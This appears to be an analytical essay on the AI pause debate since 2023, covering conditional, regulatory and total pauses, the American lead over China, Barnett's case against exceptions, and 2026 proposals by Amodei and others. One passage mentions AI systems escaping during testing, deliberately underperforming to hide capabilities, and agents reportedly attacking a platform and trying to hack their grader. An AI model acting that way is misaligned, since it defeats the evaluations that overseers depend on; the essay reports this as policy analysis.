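Stein-Perlman also asked how much the American lead helps the two sides coordinate. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported comments on this by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent around the time of President Trump's 2026 summit in China. Bessent said the two countries would set up some kind of protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. If he was right, an American pause that used up the lead would also weaken the American position in negotiations for a wider pause.

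### Should a pause wait for dangerous models?

The anonymous researcher's conditional pause would start later than the halt in the open letter. Once a model reached a set level of riskiness, its developer would have to stop improving it until the developer could show that the danger would not arise. In the researcher's rough example, developers would pause once a system passed ten of twelve tasks that measure whether it can copy itself and operate without help. The tasks came from ARC Evals, a testing group since renamed METR, though the researcher wanted a better test than this.

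Waiting would give safety researchers more powerful models to study. Evidence of danger would also be clearer by then, so the public and governments might accept a longer pause. Many more people would support a rule against building very dangerous systems than a ban on everything larger than GPT-4, especially since the rule would not make anyone give up what they were already doing. The researcher thought this support would make the pause easier to enforce on all the relevant developers.

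The researcher also worried that national rules would hold back careful laboratories and leave foreign ones free. The researcher argued that this would be less of a problem with a later pause, partly because AI would be advancing more slowly by then. Companies had been able to multiply their spending because it started so low, but they couldn't keep doing so forever. So far, progress has sped up instead. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. An outsider that kept going during such a period could gain more ability in a month than it could have in 2023.

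Holly Elmore had already answered an extreme version of the case for waiting, in which the world stops just short of superintelligence. She didn't see how anyone could know where that line was or how long it would take to win support for a pause and put it into effect, so she thought trying to time it exactly would be risky. She also wanted to stop early enough to leave a margin of safety for non-compliance, because a single breach could be fatal if the next step beyond the line is superintelligence.

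The researcher's plan included a margin for error, so it isn't quite the plan Elmore attacked, but somebody still has to decide how wide that margin should be. Manheim argued in the comments that governments needed a limit on size until a regulator was ready, because nobody could write a clear criterion for too much risk. The researcher replied that "more powerful than GPT-4" was also a criterion for too much risk, and a worse one than the ARC tasks.

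A conditional pause also depends on reliable tests. The researcher accepted that the pause would fail if an AI system escaped during training or testing, or deliberately did badly to hide what it could do, but thought the chance of either was negligible before a system passed ten of the twelve tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei wrote that they also tried to hack into the system that graded them. This suggests that the tests would have to trigger the pause early, while their results could still be trusted. It doesn't refute the researcher, because agents able to do that might well have passed ten of the tasks long before.

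The leaders' limited lead favours a later pause, provided that someone can recognise the right moment. A pause of a few months shortly before models became dangerous might fit inside an eight-month lead, while one that began in 2023 would have had to hold off outsiders for years. Stein-Perlman thought people would be able to see crunch time coming about a year ahead by observing models that were nearly dangerous. He gave no criteria when a commenter asked for them, and another commenter insisted that the world was already in crunch time, even more so since GPT-4.

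### Amodei's plan to slow down

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He had an interest in this view of 2023, since a pause would have stopped his company, but it matches what the anonymous researcher argued at the time.

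Amodei proposed slowing AI down without halting it. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Bauschard (2026) reported in *The Race to What?* that Amodei argued democracies could slow down only by as much as the American lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If those projects got ahead, he warned, they would risk losing control of AI, and even if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily.

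If Chinese developers keep to the normal American pace, each month of delay uses up a month of lead, whether a company stops for one month or works at half speed for two. An eight-month lead is then too short for the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. If export controls and tighter secrecy held China to half the American pace, the same lead would allow a full stop of up to sixteen months. Without such measures, a delay longer than the lead would require China to slow down as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, but he still called an outright pause infeasible and undesirable.

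Anthropic also took some steps alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reported that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. In 2023 Stein-Perlman rated a careful leading laboratory slowing down alone as "bad", partly because he thought it should save its lead for crunch time. If crunch time has come, the delay is the kind of use he wanted the lead saved for. At r = 1, a six-week delay would shorten the lead over China by six weeks. It would probably do more harm to Anthropic's position against American competitors, which are much closer.

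Within days of Amodei's first essay, Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) repeated the familiar objection in its title. Bauschard agreed that the United States couldn't simply stop while China continued, but questioned what the lead was supposed to be in. One country might have the best model while the other had more robots, factories and trained engineers, and a benchmark advantage matters militarily only if it gives one side a capability the other can't counter. He also warned that a very large American lead could tempt China to move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

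## Where did Scott Alexander say the participants landed?

The fear that a slowdown would help China also recurs throughout Scott Alexander's summary of the debate on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He sorted the participants' opinions into five categories, and each implies a different way of handling actors who won't comply.

| Category | Whom he linked with it | Treatment of non-compliant actors |
|---|---|---|
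| Simple pause: stop for six months or somewhat longer | No debater | None, so they catch up |
| Surgical pause: stop just before AI becomes dangerous | The anonymous researcher, with points from Stein-Perlman | The leader stops only while its lead lasts |
| Regulatory pause: stop until a regulator can vet new models | Manheim and Larsen | Chip restrictions for countries that neither cooperate nor regulate AI themselves |
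| Total stop | Bensinger, with Elmore close by | Export bans, then diplomacy or coercion |
| No pause | Belrose | They are a reason not to pause |

Many of the debaters had signed the open letter, but none defended its six-month pause. Alexander thought the letter was a watered-down compromise that people had signed to show support for something else. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big training run, so the pause might not have stopped anything. If it had, the companies that cared most about safety would have been the most likely to obey it.

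He illustrated the surgical pause with an example in which the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind. The West should then pause for 1.9999 years, using almost the whole lead for safety research. This needs nobody else's consent, and a single leading laboratory could do it. But nobody may know when danger is close or how long the lead is, so supporters of the idea advised caution about both. Dickens (2026) has since argued in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that waiting also makes a pause harder to bring about, though he expects international coordination to be difficult either way.

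The case for a regulatory pause was that regulators usually err towards blocking too much. Alexander's example was America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he said had prevented any major accident since 1975 by keeping companies from building plants at all. (He overstated this, since dozens of reactors already under way opened after 1975, and one at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979.) An overcautious AI regulator might likewise bring progress almost to a halt. But its rules would apply only in its own country, so the plan still depends on other countries having similarly strict regulators.

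Alexander thought a total stop might gain a few decades, but that countries outside it would eventually make good enough chips of their own. Stopping them would then take either "a diplomatic miracle" or coercion. He mentioned Israel's covert efforts to slow Iran's nuclear programme as a model for coercion short of war, but warned that great powers doing this to each other could start a wider conflict.

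Alexander described Barnett and Pope separately because they didn't fit the scheme. Pope mainly feared that AI would concentrate power in dictators or corporations, and favoured rules that would help small laboratories catch up with large ones. Stein-Perlman wanted as few leading laboratories as possible, so he and Pope would have disagreed about whether it was a problem for a follower to catch up.

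Alexander complained that most participants "posted their manifesto and went home" instead of debating each other, except in the comments under Belrose's essay. This is a little harsh, since Bensinger's whole post was a reply to Manheim, and Manheim and Stein-Perlman both challenged Barnett at length in the comments under his essay.

### Alexander's own conclusion

Alexander was willing to consider a regulatory or surgical pause. He wanted a strong one if its supporters could get other countries to join, and otherwise a weaker one that wouldn't leave America behind hostile countries. He opposed giving up AI for good. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI, civilisation had a more than 50% chance of ending or being in steep decline within a century.

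He also argued that "China will never agree!" is not a reason to avoid negotiations. A government can negotiate a treaty and then refuse to sign unless enough other countries do. The objection would work only if starting talks created so much political momentum that the country ended up signing a treaty rigged against it. This is a good answer to the worry about open refusal, because a refusal is visible before anyone has given anything up, but it doesn't help with a country that signs and then cheats.

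Alexander expected any pause to be temporary, because people would eventually be able to train advanced AI on a laptop. With an online forecasting tool, he got a date of 2040 for the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world. When he changed the settings to severely restrict everyone's computing power, the latest date he could get was 2070. The maximum delay of thirty years therefore comes from one simple model, and it assumes that non-compliant countries are short of chips too.

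Alexander thought that a pause which kept America ahead might be easier than it sounded, because China had so far only copied American advances and had not yet shown it could do cutting-edge research. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports him. Chinese models have stayed roughly eight months behind the American frontier, as one would expect of a capable imitator. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a critical reply to one of his later essays, he still described China's strategy as a "fast follow" focused on applications.

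But a steady gap doesn't show that Chinese laboratories can't do original research. They have kept pace with much less hardware, which is hard to do by copying alone. The gap also doesn't show what they would do with nobody to follow. And eight months is a third of the two years in his example, so it allows a correspondingly shorter surgical pause.

### Barnett's case against exceptions

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) was more about a pause succeeding than failing. He saw a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end date. A temporary pause might continue past its planned end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for a planned three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. An AI pause could be prolonged in the same way if companies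 had to prove their systems safe, which Barnett doubted anyone could do within decades.

Barnett thought keeping such a pause going would be much harder than starting one, and compared it to preventing tax havens. Governments would collect more tax if they all kept rates on capital high, but any country that cuts its rate attracts money from the rest, so havens persist. A country that broke an AI ban might gain far more. Barnett suggested that it could become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

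Falling costs would also put the technology within reach of more countries and companies. Barnett reckoned, from an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, that about 10²⁴ operations should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That much computation cost around $1 million in 2023, and the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. If a worldwide ban raised the cost of making hardware by 1,000%, or elevenfold, it would take about 3.5 halvings (log₂ 11) to undo the increase, which is seven to ten years at the historical rate.

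Better training methods would shorten this. Barnett cited an estimate that in computer vision the computation needed for a given result halved every nine months. If that held for AI in general and hardware prices halved every 2.5 years, the ban's effect on costs would last only

$$t = \frac{\log_2 11}{\frac{1}{2.5} + \frac{1}{0.75}} \approx 2 \text{ years}$$

This is the pessimistic end of the range, because the ban might also slow progress. As one commenter pointed out, chips get cheaper so quickly partly because selling them is profitable, and an elevenfold rise in costs would hurt sales.

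Barnett thought that stopping improvements in methods would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech, because those improvements come from small experiments and shared ideas. He tentatively concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. When a reader suggested that dictators might fear AI enough to accept a ban, he answered that a single successful defector would undo it.

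Another commenter thought even Barnett's 10% was much too high. He listed ten governments that could compete in AI despite sanctions and gave each a 20% chance of agreeing to pause. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all ten would agree would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Somebody correctly replied that the decisions wouldn't be independent, since every government would see the same evidence of danger. The figure is therefore far too low. But the first commenter also noted that the reward for defecting grows with each country that pauses, and shared evidence doesn't remove that incentive.

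### The argument about housing

Alexander wasn't convinced that a lasting ban needed a police state, since governments can stop a great deal just by making it tiresome. He wrote that California had effectively banned building houses, which people a century ago would have thought impossible without a police state.

Barnett replied by email that people a century ago did foresee it. In 1926 the US Supreme Court upheld zoning, which lets local governments restrict what people build on their land, and opponents at the time feared this sort of outcome. More importantly, he argued that an AI ban, unlike a housing ban, can't have exceptions. He wrote that an American ban would achieve little if developers could train the same systems in Switzerland.

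Alexander answered only the historical point. He said the law may permit something that would still surprise everyone, such as a 99% tax rate on the middle class. He didn't expect regulation to hold AI back for decades, but he said "maybe" because of the history, and he thought this was more likely than a global police state.

The Swiss objection still holds. California's housing rules work, in their way, even though builders can build as many houses as they like in Texas, but an AI ban that merely moved the work to another country would have failed at its main purpose. The housing example does show that a government can easily stifle a domestic industry, which matters if most of the leading AI developers are in that country.

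But Barnett's argument depends on how long the ban has to last. As long as training a frontier model takes a huge data centre full of imported chips, other countries can detect a Swiss exception and cut off its supply of chips. The exception becomes unmanageable once the chips are cheap and common. Barnett himself thought a police state would be necessary only after a few decades, yet he counted any open-ended delay of more than ten years as an indefinite pause. A pause of fifteen or twenty years would meet his definition but avoid his strongest objection.

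Stein-Perlman and Alexander both doubted that tyranny was the likely result. Stein-Perlman thought people and states would almost certainly give up the pause rather than accept tyranny. Alexander called the worry about world dictatorship silly, because global treaties fail by going unsigned or by not working, and voters would turn against a ban that reached their laptops. If they are right, tyranny is less of a danger, but a long ban would probably collapse. Barnett had allowed for that, writing that his argument could be about either whether a long pause was feasible or what its drawbacks would be.

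### Complaints from Elmore and Sourbut

Elmore complained to Alexander in an email that he had adopted the opponents' view of the debate by treating a simple pause and a regulatory one as separate proposals. She wrote that campaigners like her mostly wanted a long pause that would give safety research or regulation time to succeed, or keep everyone alive if making AI safe proved impossible. She also thought he had treated continued AI development as the default.

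She had a point about Alexander's categories. No one in the debate defended the simple pause, yet he used it to introduce the problem of rivals catching up. The pause she proposed would have left time to build enforcement. But classifying it as long and regulatory doesn't make China take part, and a longer pause gives those outside it more time to catch up.

Oliver Sourbut, who had written on the EA Forum during the debate about loose talk of US–China competition, objected to the phrase "bad actors (eg China)". He commented that some people in San Francisco openly wanted to build AI that would replace humanity, and that Meta's leaders had spent years dismissing the risks. He pointed out that companies, not governments, were developing advanced AI at the time, and that China's government had so far done more to restrain it than America's.

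Sourbut also thought the 1.9999-year pause made no sense. If the AI at the end of it could kill everyone, Sourbut argued, the pause should last as long as it took to make the system safe, and being in the bloc that built it first would be no victory. Alexander was partly paraphrasing other people, but the criticism of the example is sound, because the example assumes that a careful Western laboratory that runs out of time is still much better than a Chinese one. Sourbut's examples also show that some of the developers least likely to stop voluntarily were subject to American law, so a US government that wanted a pause could have forced them to stop.

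### The dialogue of March 2026

Alexander returned to the subject in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a satirical dialogue. A supporter proposes that America negotiate a mutual, enforceable pause with China, and an opponent keeps replying that China would win if America paused alone. The supporter suggests better objections, such as that China might refuse to sign or might sign and cheat, but the opponent ignores them. The supporter says, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" and quotes the campaign group PauseAI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher David Krueger, all of whom want an international one.

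The opponent doesn't much resemble the critics of 2023. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose wrote that even an enforced global pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. She discussed a partial pause because she expected governments to produce one. Barnett argued against a worldwide ban. Stein-Perlman criticised an American moratorium but thought well of a strong treaty.

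Still, the misunderstanding in the dialogue goes back to 2023. Manheim had to tell Belrose that he too rejected a halt by one country alone, and he accused Barnett of attacking a kind of pause that hardly anyone in the debate was proposing. Barnett replied that tens of thousands of people had signed the open letter and that he was entitled to take their words at face value.

Readers of the dialogue disagreed about whether it was fair even to the critics of 2026. One called it the worst straw man he had ever read, while another said arguments with prominent opponents really did go like that. Some raised objections that the opponent in the dialogue never makes. One wrote that a mutual pause on training would still let China catch up in chip-making, so America's lead would be much smaller when China eventually cheated. Another suspected that American intelligence agencies would cheat as well.

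Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made a more serious case the same month in *Press Play To Continue*. He accepted that advocates wanted a treaty but didn't think the choice would be theirs. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had just introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. Leicht argued that a coalition worried about jobs, the environment and big technology companies would pass a domestic moratorium before the elections and leave the treaty for later. Any country that then stayed out could become a "compute haven", much like the tax havens in Barnett's argument.

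Alexander had allowed for this exception in 2023, when he wrote that negotiations would be harmless unless they created unstoppable momentum towards a bad deal. In Leicht's version, the momentum comes from domestic politics. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply on LessWrong, predicted that national security officials would oppose a unilateral pause, and that the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht answered that this would require a movement strong enough to get a pause through Congress but too weak to stop officials from delaying it for months or years.

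The bill would begin in America without waiting for China, so it's hard to keep saying that almost nobody proposes a unilateral pause. It isn't quite the kind Leicht warned about, because it would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections, which would give those countries a reason to adopt some.

Elmore's later remarks are another partial exception. Fortune has since identified her as the executive director of PauseAI US. In a Forum discussion, someone pointed out that PauseAI, the group Alexander quoted, said on its website that "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now." Elmore replied that the ideal was for everyone to pause, but that each developer had a moral duty to stop regardless of what the others did. She personally thought an American pause would be safer than none, because competitors would lose the research they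 imitate. Another participant agreed that this would slow competitors somewhat, but expected them to catch up anyway.

Barnett has moved further from the advocates. He joined Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate jobs, and so has a commercial interest in the question. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages, although governments may manage to delay it. They said there are no human clones because cloning would take many decades to give any country an edge. In an undated comment, Barnett wrote that he would rather America won a technological race than China, but preferred cooperating with China to racing it by dangerous means.

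In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He thinks nearly a billion people would die in that decade whom faster medical progress might have saved. Since he now doubts that delay would reduce the risk much, he would presumably oppose a long pause even if every country observed it.
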